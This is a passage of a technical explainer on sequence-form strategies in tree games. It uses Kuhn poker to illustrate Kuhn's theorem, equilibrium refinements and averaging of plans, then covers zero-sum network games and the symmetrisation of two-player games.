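Converting between plans and vectors also preserves equilibria. A player who can gain by switching to another behavioural plan can gain exactly as much by switching to that plan's vector, and vice versa. A pair of vectors is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when the corresponding plans are, and an ε-equilibrium keeps the same ε. To find a best reply, Piliouras and colleagues convert the opponent's plan to a vector, solve a linear programme for the best vector against it, and convert the solution back to a plan.

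### Kuhn's theorem

We can use the same quotient to prove Kuhn's theorem that, under perfect recall, every mixed plan is realisation equivalent to some behavioural plan. Two plans are realisation equivalent if they give every node of the tree the same probability, whatever the other players do.

Adding up the probabilities of the pure plans that prescribe each sequence gives a sequence-form vector, and the quotients turn this vector into that behavioural plan. Each quotient is the probability that the player's randomly chosen pure plan prescribes action $a$, given that it prescribes all the earlier actions in $\sigma_h$. The behavioural plan has the same vector as the mixed plan, so both reach every node with the same probability. In his survey, von Stengel obtains Kuhn's theorem as a corollary in this way.

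Some correlations disappear in the conversion. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker tosses a coin before the deal. On heads, she will bet with the Jack and fold the Queen to a bet, and on tails she will check with the Jack and call with the Queen. Under the equivalent behavioural plan, she bets with the Jack half the time and independently calls with the Queen half the time. Losing the correlation doesn't affect the result because she holds only one card in a hand. A correlation along a single path does matter, and the quotient preserves it. In the earlier example, where she tosses a coin to decide whether to bet with the King or to check and then call, the quotient gives a calling probability of 1.

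The theorem also has a converse. Given a behavioural plan, the player can produce a random pure plan by drawing an action at every information set before the game starts, independently and with the behavioural plan's probabilities. The chance that the pure plan contains all the actions in a given sequence is the product of those actions' probabilities, since the draws at other information sets don't affect it.

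Converting a behavioural plan into an equivalent mixture of pure plans does not require perfect recall, only that no path cross the same information set twice. If a player could come to the same crossroads twice without noticing, a behavioural plan could have her turn left once and right once. No mixture of pure plans could match that behaviour, because each pure plan would make her turn the same way both times.

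Farina (2021) argues in the other direction in *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces*, starting from Kuhn's theorem and concluding that the polytope is the convex hull of the pure plans' vectors.

### Kuhn poker and the case 0/0

The table shows the first player's equilibrium plan with $a=1/3$, the largest value of $a$ in the family. The first four columns of numbers are her sequence-form weights, and the last two are the quotients.

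| Card | Check | Bet | Check, then fold | Check, then call | Probability of betting | Probability of calling after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| King | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0/0 |

With the Jack and the Queen, division recovers the equilibrium probabilities. With the King, checking has weight zero and the second quotient is undefined.

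The published proof by Piliouras and colleagues divides by the weight without treating this case. To fill the gap, the player can use any distribution there. Von Stengel suggests giving each action the same probability, which in this example means calling half the time. The telescoping argument above covers every choice. The path to such a point contains an action that the player takes with probability zero, so her later probabilities cannot affect the payoff. They cannot affect the equilibrium either, because no strategy the opponent switches to can bring her to a decision that her own plan rules out.

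*Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) distinguishes complete plans from partial plans, which cover only the information sets a player might reach. Each sequence-form vector corresponds to exactly one partial plan and usually to many complete ones.

Some of the complete plans contain bad moves. Suppose the first player means to bet with the King but checks by accident, and the second player bets. Calling wins 2 for certain and folding loses 1. A plan that folds here is still part of a Nash equilibrium, because the accident has probability zero and so the moves after it don't affect the plan's expected payoff.

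Approximate solutions have a milder form of this problem. If the vector gives checking with the King a weight of 0.001, then always folding afterwards loses at most 0.003 chips on average when she holds that card. An algorithm that stops at a small ε may well leave such a mistake uncorrected.

An information set with weight 0 can be reached only through the player's own mistake. The quotient is well defined after an opponent's mistake, but the resulting play can still be foolish. Koller and Pfeffer, whom Miltersen and Sørensen quote, noticed this in the output of their game-solving software. In their example, a player is sure to win \$1 against a perfect opponent, but the opponent makes a mistake that lets her win \$10,000 at once. A plan that ignores this opportunity and goes on to win \$1 can still be minimax optimal.

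An equilibrium plan can respond badly to an opponent's blunder even when all its probabilities are defined. In a small example, the opponent either pays \$1 or blunders, and after a blunder the player takes either \$10,000 or \$1. If she plans to take \$1, the opponent loses \$1 either way, so paying is a best reply. If he pays, her plan for the blunder doesn't affect her payoff, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Her weight for reaching the decision is 1 and her weight for taking \$10,000 is 0, so the probability of taking \$10,000 is 0/1 = 0, and choosing undefined probabilities sensibly would not change it.

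### Forcing small probabilities

Game theorists deal with both kinds of mistake by requiring every action to have at least a small probability. They find an equilibrium of this restricted game and then let the minimum shrink to zero. While the minimum is positive, every sequence has positive weight, so every quotient is defined. Every information set also has some chance of being reached, so bad play there lowers the player's expected payoff.

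There are two standard ways to set the minimum. Reinhard Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium, from 1975, requires every action to have probability at least ε. In terms of weights this is

$$x_{\sigma_h a}\ge \varepsilon\,x_{\sigma_h},$$

which is still linear. Eric van Damme defined quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984. Miltersen and Sørensen showed that one can find such an equilibrium with the condition

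$$x_\sigma\ge\varepsilon^{|\sigma|},$$

where $|\sigma|$ is the number of actions in the sequence.

In the \$10,000 example, the opponent now has to blunder with probability at least ε. Taking the larger prize gains the player at least 9,999ε dollars on average, so she takes it as often as the restriction allows, and in the limit as ε goes to 0 she always takes it.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the first player, holding the King, checks no more often than she must, so that checking has weight 0.01. Calling is better than folding because the second player now has to bet sometimes, so the first player keeps the weight of "check, then fold" at its minimum of 0.0001. This leaves 0.0099 for "check, then call", and her probability of calling is 0.0099/0.01 = 0.99. As ε shrinks, this probability approaches 1. The weights all approach zero, and dividing their limits would give 0/0 again, so one has to compute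 the quotients before taking the limit, as Miltersen and Sørensen stress.

The two conditions give the same numbers here, but they can differ in other games. Miltersen and Sørensen use a game with a single player, who can stop and receive 0, or continue and then choose between 0 and −1. Under Selten's condition, if she continues, she must choose −1 with probability at least ε, so she continues as rarely as possible, and in the limit she always stops. Under the other condition, the sequence "continue, then −1" must have weight at least $\varepsilon^2$ however often she continues. Continuing more often therefore doesn't lower her expected payoff, and any probability between ε and 1−ε is optimal. A player guards against her own future mistakes as well as other people's in an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, but only against other people's in a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

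Guarding against everything can lead to worse plans. A plan is weakly dominated if some other plan is never worse and is sometimes better. Mertens (1995) constructed a two-player voting game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated plan. Quasi-perfect equilibria never use one, so Mertens considered them the better concept.

Quasi-perfect equilibria have been hard to compute in practice. Miltersen and Sørensen proved that one can be computed in polynomial time for a two-player zero-sum game, by solving a linear programme with a single, sufficiently small ε. However, the ε that their formula guarantees to be small enough is about $10^{-5883}$ for Leduc poker with five ranks of cards, according to Farina, Gatti and Sandholm in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot handle such numbers,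 and exact arithmetic is slow.

An algorithm published in 2018 starts with a much larger ε. It solves the linear programme and then tests whether the set of variables that determines the solution would stay optimal for every smaller ε. If so, it computes the limit directly. Otherwise, it halves ε and tries again. For the five-rank game, it stopped at ε = 1/2560 and took about 7 seconds, compared with 28 minutes for the older method. On Leduc poker with nine ranks, which has 32,724 leaves, computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium took about 52 seconds and an extensive-form perfect one about 23 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

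A refinement can be worth the extra time only against opponents who make mistakes, since every equilibrium plan in a two-player zero-sum game already guarantees the value of the game. Even then, excluding dominated plans may be enough. Farina and colleagues cite experiments by Čermák and co-authors on two small poker games, in which undominated equilibria did as well as quasi-perfect ones against two models of a fallible opponent. They add that this does not hold in general. Poker has few dominated plans because an opponent can nearly always make another mistake later, so a plan that passes up a gain in the hope of a later mistake may still be undominated.

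### Averaging plans

Many algorithms for solving games produce a long series of plans and return their average. They must average the plans' sequence-form vectors. Averaging the behavioural probabilities instead gives unused instructions as much weight as used ones, as in the earlier coin-flip example, and can produce a bad plan even if every plan in the series is an equilibrium plan.

The two endpoints of the first player's family of optimal strategies in Kuhn poker illustrate this. At $a=1/3$, the King's ratio is 0/0, so we may choose to have the player fold there. The table compares the two ways of averaging for the King.

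| With the King | Probability of betting | Probability of calling after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at $a=0$ | 0 | 1 |
| Plan at $a=1/3$, filled in with "fold" | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of the vectors, then division | 1/2 | 1 |

In the average of the vectors, "check" and "check, then call" both have weight 1/2, so the quotient is 1. With the other two cards, both methods give the same result. The vector average is the equilibrium plan with $a=1/6$, and it guarantees the first player the value of the game, $-1/18$.

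Averaging the probabilities does not give an equilibrium plan. When the first player has the King, a quarter of the time she checks and would fold to a bet. She gets $-7/72$ against the second player's equilibrium plan. He can do better by betting after every check and calling a bet only with the King, which reduces her payoff to $-2/9$, four times her equilibrium loss.

The general formula shows what went wrong. Let $\beta^1,\dots,\beta^T$ be the plans and $x^1,\dots,x^T$ their vectors. Converting the average vector gives

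$$\bar\beta(a)=\frac{\sum_{t} x^t_{\sigma_h}\,\beta^t(a)}{\sum_{t} x^t_{\sigma_h}} .$$

This average weights each plan in proportion to how often the player's own actions under it lead towards $h$. A plan that never leads there has weight zero, so the arbitrary instruction to fold has no effect.

Piliouras and colleagues correctly average the vectors first, then convert the mean to a behavioural plan. An algorithm that does this needs to store only a running total of the vectors, not the earlier plans, and do the division only once, at the end.

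## What is a zero-sum network of tree games, and how does it differ from a two-player game?

A network game joins many two-player games. Each player is a node of a graph, and each edge is a game between the two players at its ends. A player's payoff is the sum of her earnings across all her edges. Piliouras and colleagues put an extensive-form game with perfect recall on every edge. Their example is an online poker site, where users play two-player poker against different opponents for different stakes, and each wants to maximise her total winnings.

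Each player chooses a single plan and uses it in all her games. If $x_u$ is the sequence-form vector of player $u$, and $A^{uv}$ is her payoff matrix against her neighbour $v$, then her expected payoff is

$$U_u(x)=x_u^\top\sum_{v} A^{uv}x_v,$$

where the sum runs over her neighbours. Nash equilibrium means the same as before, but a deviation can now affect all of a player's games at once.

Each term in this formula involves at most two players, which keeps the description of the game short. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 joint outcomes, so a general game needs 10,240 payoffs. If every pair plays a separate game, the 45 edges need eight payoffs each, or 360 in total. However, three people playing for a single pot would not normally fit this form, because one player's winnings can depend on the other two at once.

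The network is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs always sum to zero. For networks of one-shot games, Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming still finds an equilibrium, as it does for two players, but that several other convenient properties of two-player games no longer hold.

### A ring of poker players

Suppose three players sit in a ring and play Kuhn poker in pairs. Player 1 has the first seat against player 2, player 2 against player 3, and player 3 against player 1. All bets and antes in these three games are multiplied by 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The player in the first seat loses 1/18 of the stake on average, so the equilibrium payoffs are as follows:

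| Player | From the first seat | From the second seat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-1/18$ | $+3/18$ | $2/18$ |
| 2 | $-2/18$ | $+1/18$ | $-1/18$ |
| 3 | $-3/18$ | $+2/18$ | $-1/18$ |

Player 1 comes out ahead because she has the better seat in the most expensive game.

We could compute this table from the two-player solution because each player always knows which game she is playing. Her information sets in one game are separate from those in the other, so her plan consists of two independent plans, and she maximises her total payoff by maximising her payoff in each game. The equilibria of the ring are therefore exactly the combinations of equilibria of its three edges. The second-seat plans are unique, and each first-seat plan has its own parameter $a$ between 0 and 1/3, so the set of equilibria is a three-dimensional cube.

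### When one plan has to serve against two opponents

An information set can also contain points from different edges. A player at such a set does not know which opponent she is facing and must use the same probabilities against each, which links the games.

Take a player who has the first seat in two games of Kuhn poker, one at stake 1 and one at stake 2, and who cannot tell them apart. Let $x$ be her vector, $y$ that of the opponent at stake 1 and $z$ that of the opponent at stake 2. With $A$ the first player's payoff matrix from ordinary Kuhn poker, she earns

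$$x^\top A y+2\,x^\top A z=3\,x^\top A\left(\frac{y+2z}{3}\right).$$

So she is in effect playing for stake 3 against the average of her opponents, weighted by stake.

This allows equilibria in which neither opponent plays well on his own. Suppose the stake-1 opponent always bluffs with the Jack after a check and always calls a bet with the Queen, while the stake-2 opponent never does either. Their weighted average does both with probability 1/3, which is the second player's equilibrium plan, so any plan from the first player's equilibrium family is a best reply. Against these plans, neither opponent can gain by changing how often he bluffs or calls, so all three players are in equilibrium.

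If she could tell her opponents apart, she would exploit both. Against the one who always bluffs, she would call every bet with the Queen and never bluff with the Jack. Against the other, she would bluff with the Jack and fold the Queen to any bet. In each game she would win an average of 1/6 of the stake instead of losing 1/18. The players' strategies are therefore not an equilibrium of either game by itself, although they are an equilibrium of the network.

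### Consistency

Some ways of merging information sets would make the sequence form unusable, so Piliouras and colleagues exclude them with a condition they call consistency. It requires that the same sequence of a player's own actions lead to every point in one of her information sets, even if the points are on different edges. Within a single edge, this is perfect recall.

In the ring, suppose player 1 has the Queen and faces a bet, but cannot tell which of her two games she is in. She must already have checked if she is playing against player 2, but has not yet moved if she is playing against player 3. The network is therefore not consistent, even though each game has perfect recall on its own.

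Let $q$ be her probability of calling at the merged information set. Her weight for calling against player 3 is $x_{\text{call}}=q$. Against player 2 it is $x_{\text{check-call}}=q\,x_{\text{check}}$. Eliminating $q$ gives

$$x_{\text{check-call}}=x_{\text{call}}\,x_{\text{check}},$$

which no system of linear equations can express. The difficulty is the same as when a player forgets her card, except that here she has lost track of her own move.

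Consistency ensures that the weight of a point in the tree is the same whichever edge we use to compute it. Piliouras and colleagues need this to convert between plans and vectors. The conversion otherwise works as it does for two players.

### The treeplex of a player with several games

To describe all the plans of such a player, we list each of her sequences once, even if it occurs on several edges. We then write one equation for each information set, as before, and add $x_\varnothing=1$. This again gives a system $E_ux_u=e_u$, $x_u\ge0$, whose solutions form her treeplex.

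Its size depends on what she knows about her opponents. The table shows three possibilities for a player who has the first seat in two games of Kuhn poker.

| When she can tell her opponents apart | Variables | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 25 | 13 |
| Only when an opponent bets after her check | 19 | 10 |
| Never | 13 | 7 |

If a player knows her opponent from the start, her treeplex is the product of the two games' treeplexes, with a single shared entry for the empty sequence. If she never knows, it is the treeplex of one game. If she learns who her opponent is only after checking, she has one weight for checking with each card, which scales a product of two simplices, one for her choice between folding and calling against each opponent. Every player in the ring also has 25 variables and 13 equations, because each seat contributes 12 non-empty sequences and six information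 sets.

Piliouras and colleagues define the same polytope in their variant with separate entries for decision points and leaves. Each edge's part of the vector must satisfy that edge's constraints, and entries on different edges must be equal if they follow the same action at the same information set.

### Zero-sum on every edge, or only in total

The simplest way to build a zero-sum network is to make every edge zero-sum, as in the ring. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou studied one-shot games of this kind in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem* (2009). In terms of matrices, $A^{vu}=-(A^{uv})^\top$ on every edge. The more general requirement is only that

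$$\sum_u U_u(x)=0$$

for every choice of plans $x$. Money can then appear on one edge as long as it disappears on another.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game between evaders and inspectors. Each evader picks an exit. Every exit is in exactly one inspector's jurisdiction, and each inspector checks one exit in her own. An inspector wins 1 for each evader who picked the exit she checks. If nobody checks an evader's exit, he wins 1 in his game with the inspector in charge of it, and she loses nothing. All other payoffs are zero.

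Suppose there is one evader and two inspectors, each with two exits. If the evader picks one of the first inspector's exits, the payoffs in his game with that inspector sum to 1, and the payoffs in his game with the second sum to 0. If he picks one of the second inspector's exits, the sums are reversed. Neither edge has a constant sum, but the network's total payoff is always 1. With more evaders, the total equals the number of evaders. Subtracting this constant from any one player's payoff makes the network zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.

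One can also describe the same game so that every edge has a constant sum. The evader receives 1 at the start, as part of his game with the first inspector, and any inspector who catches him takes it. He still ends up with 1 if he escapes and 0 if he is caught, and the inspectors' payoffs don't change. But the payoffs in his game with the first inspector now always sum to 1, and those in his game with the second always sum to 0.

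Cai and Daskalakis proved in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* (2011) that such a conversion exists for every globally zero-sum network of one-shot games and leaves every player's payoff unchanged in every outcome. The constants may differ between edges. The theorem also covers tree games if we treat each pure plan as a strategy. The global definition therefore adds fewer new games than it seems to, but it lets a modeller use the payoffs in their natural form.

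For one-shot games, Cai and colleagues found a polynomial-time test for whether a network is globally zero-sum, even though the condition applies to every combination of strategies and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. The players' total payoff is constant exactly when no player can change it by switching from one strategy to another, whatever the others do. For each switch, the change in the total is a linear function of the other players' mixed strategies, so a linear programme can find its maximum. If this maximum is zero for every switch, the network has a constant sum, and the total at any single outcome shows whether that constant is zero.

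The formal definition of tree games given by Piliouras and colleagues mistakenly requires $U_u=0$ for each player $u$ separately, under every combination of pure plans. Under this definition, every payoff would be zero and every choice of plans would be an equilibrium. Even two-player Kuhn poker would not satisfy it. The paper's introduction correctly requires the players' payoffs to sum to zero, and the proofs use only the sum.

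### Equilibrium payoffs and guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, and her equilibrium plan guarantees it against any opponent. Both facts depend on the opponent gaining whatever she loses. He cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so he cannot hurt her by doing so either. In a network, a neighbour may also be playing games with others, so his total gain need not equal her loss.

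Cai and colleagues show the effect with three players, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Player $a$ can only choose heads, while $b$ and $c$ can choose heads or tails. Player $a$ wins 1 from $b$ if their choices match and loses 1 to $b$ otherwise. Player $b$ likewise wins 1 from $c$ if their choices match and loses 1 to $c$ otherwise. Players $a$ and $c$ do not play each other.

Suppose $c$ chooses heads. If $b$ chooses heads, he wins 1 from $c$ and loses 1 to $a$. If he chooses tails, he wins 1 from $a$ and loses 1 to $c$. He gets 0 either way, but his choice decides which neighbour wins. When he chooses tails, the payoffs of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are $(-1,0,1)$, and when he tosses a fair coin they are $(0,0,0)$. Both cases are equilibria, so $a$ and $c$ have no single value.

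In every equilibrium, $c$ always chooses heads. If she ever chose tails, $b$ would strictly prefer tails, and then $c$ would want to choose heads every time. Always choosing heads is a best reply as long as $b$ chooses tails at least half the time, and $c$'s equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.

Always choosing heads is risky for $c$, because she would lose 1 if $b$ chose heads. Her max-min plan, the one with the best worst case, is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees her 0. But she never uses this plan in an equilibrium, because $b$ would then choose tails to win from $a$, and she would do better with heads.

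The range of payoffs depends on an exact tie between $b$'s two games. Cai and Daskalakis note that each player's value is unique if the network is non-degenerate, which roughly means that it contains no such coincidences. The max-min property can fail even in a non-degenerate network. For example, if the stake between $a$ and $b$ is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the only equilibrium has $b$ tossing a fair coin and $c$ choosing heads with probability 0.95, and everyone's expected payoff is 0. If $b$ switched to always choosing heads, $c$ would lose 0.9 on average, whereas tossing a fair coin would guarantee her 0.

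In larger networks, several opponents may deviate together. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example with a defender and two attackers. The defender can relax or defend, and each attacker can attack either her or the other attacker. An attacker takes $\beta$ from the defender if he attacks her while she is relaxed. He takes $\beta$ from the other attacker if he attacks him while that attacker is attacking the defender. In one equilibrium, the defender relaxes, the attackers attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If only one attacker switched to attacking the defender, he would win $\beta$ from her and lose $\beta$ to the other attacker. If both switched, she would lose $2\beta$, though defending would have guaranteed her 0.

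MacQueen and Wright also found a condition that restores a guarantee. Suppose every edge has a constant sum, and on each edge, considered by itself, neither player could gain more than $\gamma$ by deviating. Then a player with $d$ edges can fall short of her equilibrium payoff by at most $d\gamma$, whatever the others do. Each opponent can reduce her payoff by at most $\gamma$ on their shared edge, and these losses add up, so coordinating does not help the opponents. In the defender's case, $\gamma=\beta$ and $d=2$, so the double attack reduces her payoff by the maximum, $2\beta$. In the Kuhn ring, $\gamma=0$, so all three players are guaranteed their equilibrium payoffs.

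### Equilibrium plans that do not fit together

Equilibrium plans in two-player zero-sum games are exchangeable, so the players do not need to agree on which equilibrium to play. Exchangeability fails in another example by Cai and colleagues, in which three players form a triangle. Player $a$ wins 1 from $b$ if their choices match, $b$ wins 1 from $c$ if theirs match, and $c$ wins 1 from $a$ if theirs match. If two choices differ, the payment goes the other way.

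When all three choose heads, each player wins one game and loses the other. A player who switched to tails would still win one and lose one, so HHH is an equilibrium, and so is TTT. If $a$ takes her plan from TTT while the others keep theirs from HHH, the result is THH, where $c$ loses both her games and gets $-2$. She would win both and get 2 by switching to tails, so THH is not an equilibrium.

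The formulas for the payoffs show which combinations do work. Let $m_a$ be the probability that $a$ chooses heads minus the probability that she chooses tails, and define $m_b$ and $m_c$ in the same way. The expected payoffs are

$$m_a(m_b-m_c),\qquad m_b(m_c-m_a),\qquad m_c(m_a-m_b).$$

If the three numbers are equal, every bracket is zero and no player can gain by deviating. Conversely, suppose $m_b>m_c$. Then player $a$ always chooses heads, so $m_a=1$. If $m_b<1$, player $c$ would also always choose heads, which contradicts $m_b>m_c$. If $m_b=1$, player $b$ would do better with tails. The case $m_b<m_c$ fails in the same way, and by symmetry so does any other inequality. The equilibria are therefore exactly the cases in which all three players choose heads with the same probability.

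Each player can use any probability of heads in some equilibrium, but only if the other two use the same probability. The possible combinations of probabilities form a cube, and the equilibria are its diagonal from TTT to HHH. In the Kuhn ring, by contrast, any choice of the three parameters gives an equilibrium. The diagonal is still a convex set, and it follows from linear programming that the equilibria of every zero-sum network form one.

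Zero-sum networks do keep one property of two-player games. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and each player follows her part. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy instead. Cai and colleagues proved that, in a zero-sum network, it is then a Nash equilibrium for each player to randomize independently with the same probabilities as before. In the triangle, a mediator might toss a coin to choose between HHH and TTT. Without the mediator, each player would toss her own coin, which is also an equilibrium.

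The proof uses both the pairwise structure and the zero-sum property. A player using a fixed strategy gets the same payoff whether or not the other players correlate their choices, because she plays each game against only one of them. So following the mediator gives her at least as much as her best reply to the others' independent play. The mediated payoffs sum to zero, so the best-reply payoffs sum to at most zero. The payoffs from independent play also sum to zero, and no player's best reply gives her less than she gets from independent play. Each player's best-reply payoff must therefore equal her payoff from independent play, so nobody can gain by deviating.

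### Why there is no min-max problem to solve

In a two-player zero-sum game, solving one player's max-min problem gives her equilibrium plans. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou point out that this still works for the middle player $u$ of a star, a network in which all the other players are connected only to her. If every edge is zero-sum, she solves

$$\max_{x_u}\;\sum_v\;\min_{x_v}\;x_u^\top A^{uv}x_v,$$

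which assumes that each opponent hurts her as much as he can. The assumption is correct in equilibrium because her opponents have no other games. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, player $b$ is in the middle, and he does have a value, which is 0.

The assumption fails when the opponents also play each other. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou describe a triangle in which player $u$ plays matching pennies with $v$ and with $w$, winning if the choices match. Let the stakes be 2 against $v$ and 1 against $w$, and suppose that $w$ must also pay $v$ 10 whenever $v$ chooses heads. Then $v$ always chooses heads, whatever $u$ does. So $u$ chooses heads too, winning 2 from $v$ and losing 1 to $w$. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore 1, although each of her games is worth 0 when played alone. Her max-min plan, which is to flip a fair coin, guarantees only 0.

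Any player in a network can work out her own max-min plan, but the players' plans together might not form an equilibrium. No one player's max-min problem defines the solution of the whole network, and there is no natural way to divide three or more players into two opposing sides. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou instead introduced two artificial players, each of whom chooses strategies for everyone in the network.

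## How were one-shot games first turned into symmetric games?

A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, but Kuhn poker is not, because the first seat is worse than the second. By 1950, game theorists could turn any two-player zero-sum game into a symmetric one by having each player choose a strategy for each seat. Almost sixty years later, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou extended the idea from two-player games to games on a network.

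### Why the value is zero

Let $R$ be the row player's payoff matrix. A zero-sum game is symmetric when $R^\top=-R$, so the payoff for playing $i$ against $j$ is minus the payoff for playing $j$ against $i$. Such a matrix is called skew-symmetric, and Adler (2013) defines symmetric games by this property in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*.

A number equals its own transpose, so for any mixed plan $x$

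$$x^\top R x=(x^\top R x)^\top=x^\top R^\top x=-x^\top R x,$$

and therefore $x^\top Rx=0$. Two players who use the same plan break even on average.

The value of the game is therefore 0. Whatever plan the row player announces, the column player can copy it and hold her to 0, so she cannot guarantee more. If he announces his plan instead, she can copy it and get 0, so he cannot hold her to less. By the minimax theorem, the most she can guarantee equals the least he can hold her to, so both are 0.

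The row player therefore has a plan $x^*$ with $x^{*\top}Ry\ge0$ for every $y$. The same plan is optimal for the column player, because if the column player uses $x^*$ and the row player uses $y$, the row player earns $y^\top Rx^*=-x^{*\top}Ry\le0$. So $x^*$ is a best reply to itself, and both players using it is a symmetric equilibrium.

Solving a symmetric game thus means finding a single vector, and the value is no longer an unknown, which was convenient for early numerical work. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949) gave systems of differential equations whose steady states are solutions of symmetric games.

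### Playing both seats

John von Neumann devised the simplest way to make a game symmetric. The players toss a coin to decide who takes which seat, as chess players do to decide who gets white. Each player needs a plan for both seats before the toss. If the original game has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, a pure plan for the new game consists of one row and one column, so there are $mn$ pure plans.

Let $p$ and $q$ be one player's mixed plans for the row seat and the column seat, and let $p'$ and $q'$ be the other's. If we drop the coin and let them play both games at once, which only doubles the payoffs, the first of these players earns

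$$p^\top A q'-p'^\top A q=\begin{pmatrix}p\\q\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}0&A\\-A^\top&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p'\\q'\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block matrix is skew-symmetric. It has only $m+n$ rows, because the payoff depends on how often a player uses each row and each column, not on how she pairs them. Brown and von Neumann made a similar reduction in 1950, from a system of $mn$ equations to one of $m+n$.

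The two halves of the vector must each sum to 1. If we instead treated the block matrix as an ordinary matrix game, a player would spread a total probability of 1 over all $m+n$ strategies, and so would choose her seat as well as her plan. In Kuhn poker, both players would always choose the second seat, no hand would take place, and both would get 0. This is an equilibrium of the new game, but it contains no plan for the first seat. The plan for the second seat might also be poor, since it only has to stop the first player from winning on average.

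Gale, Kuhn and Tucker solved this problem in *On Symmetric Games* (1950) by adding one more strategy. Call the better seat white and the other black, and let $v>0$ be white's advantage. Each player chooses white, black or "hedge". If they choose different colours, they play the original game. If they make the same choice, it is a draw. A hedge wins 1 from white and loses 1 to black. The matrix, with $A$ now holding white's payoffs, is

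$$\begin{pmatrix}0&A&-\mathbf 1\\-A^\top&0&\mathbf 1\\\mathbf 1^\top&-\mathbf 1^\top&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

White now beats black, black beats hedge, and hedge beats white, as in rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium all three choices must earn 0. Hedging earns 0 only if the opponent chooses white and black equally often, and white earns 0 only if he hedges $v$ times as often as he chooses black. The probabilities of white, black and hedge are therefore

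$$\frac{1}{2+v},\qquad\frac{1}{2+v},\qquad\frac{v}{2+v}.$$

In Kuhn poker, white is the second seat and $v=1/18$, so each player takes each seat with probability 18/37 and hedges with probability 1/37. Dividing the weights on a seat's plans by 18/37 gives an optimal plan for that seat.

In 1951, George Dantzig used a matrix of the same shape to turn any linear programme into a symmetric game. The programme's constants replace the borders of ones, and dividing the other probabilities by that of the last strategy gives the programme's solution. Dantzig pointed out that the last strategy's probability can be zero, and then the game's solution may not show whether the programme has one. Adler handled this case by solving either one larger game or a series of shrinking ones. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) adds one more row to Dantzig's matrix, so that every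 optimal plan for the row player in the extended game gives either a solution of the programme or a proof that none exists.

Symmetrisation also works for two-player games that are not zero-sum. *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson, 1963) showed that each such game has two equivalent symmetric games, whose symmetric equilibria yield equilibria of the original.

### Both seats in Kuhn poker

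The sequence form makes von Neumann's construction practical for tree games. Let $x$ be a player's sequence-form vector for the first seat of Kuhn poker and $y$ her vector for the second. Joined together, they form a vector $z=(x,y)$ with 26 entries. With the 13 by 13 payoff matrix $A$ from before,

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&A\\-A^\top&0\end{pmatrix}$$

is a 26 by 26 matrix with 60 nonzero entries. If we used pure plans, each player would have $64\times64=4{,}096$ pairs to choose from, and the matrix would have almost 17 million entries.

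No hedge is needed here because the sequence-form equations fix the weight of the empty sequence at 1 in each half of the vector, so a player cannot put zero weight on either seat. The proof that the value is 0 still works, since it uses only the skew symmetry of $R$ and the minimax equation, which also holds for these polytopes.

To see that a symmetric equilibrium $z^*=(x^*,y^*)$ solves the original game, write out the condition $z^{*\top}Rz'\ge0$ for an arbitrary opponent $z'=(x',y')$:

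$$x^{*\top}Ay'\;\ge\;x'^\top Ay^*\qquad\text{for all }x'\text{ and }y'.$$

The minimum of the left side is the payoff that $x^*$ guarantees the first player, which is at most $-1/18$. The maximum of the right side is the most she can earn against $y^*$, which is at least $-1/18$. By the inequality, the minimum is at least as large as the maximum, so both equal $-1/18$, and $x^*$ and $y^*$ are optimal. A player who uses $z^*$ against a copy of herself loses an average of 1/18 in one seat and wins an average of 1/18 in the other.

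### Two players who represent a whole network

A network of one-shot games with $n$ players has a joint payoff matrix $R$ with a row and a column for every strategy of every player. The block for players $u$ and $v$ is $A^{uv}$ if they are neighbours and zero otherwise. If every edge is zero-sum, then $A^{vu}=-(A^{uv})^\top$, so $R$ is skew-symmetric.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou treat the network as a game between two representatives, who each pick a node and a strategy for it. If the two nodes are neighbours, the representatives receive the payoffs those nodes would get from each other. Bregman and Fokin had earlier solved such networks with linear programmes of exponential size, whereas each representative has only as many strategies as the nodes have in total.

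As with the choice of seats, a representative may neglect some nodes. In the earlier triangle, $u$ plays matching pennies with both $v$ and $w$. If both representatives always play for $u$ and toss a fair coin, each gets 0. Neither can do better, because $u$'s coin toss earns 0 against every strategy of $v$ and $w$. But this equilibrium provides no plans for $v$ and $w$, and in the network $u$ should choose heads.

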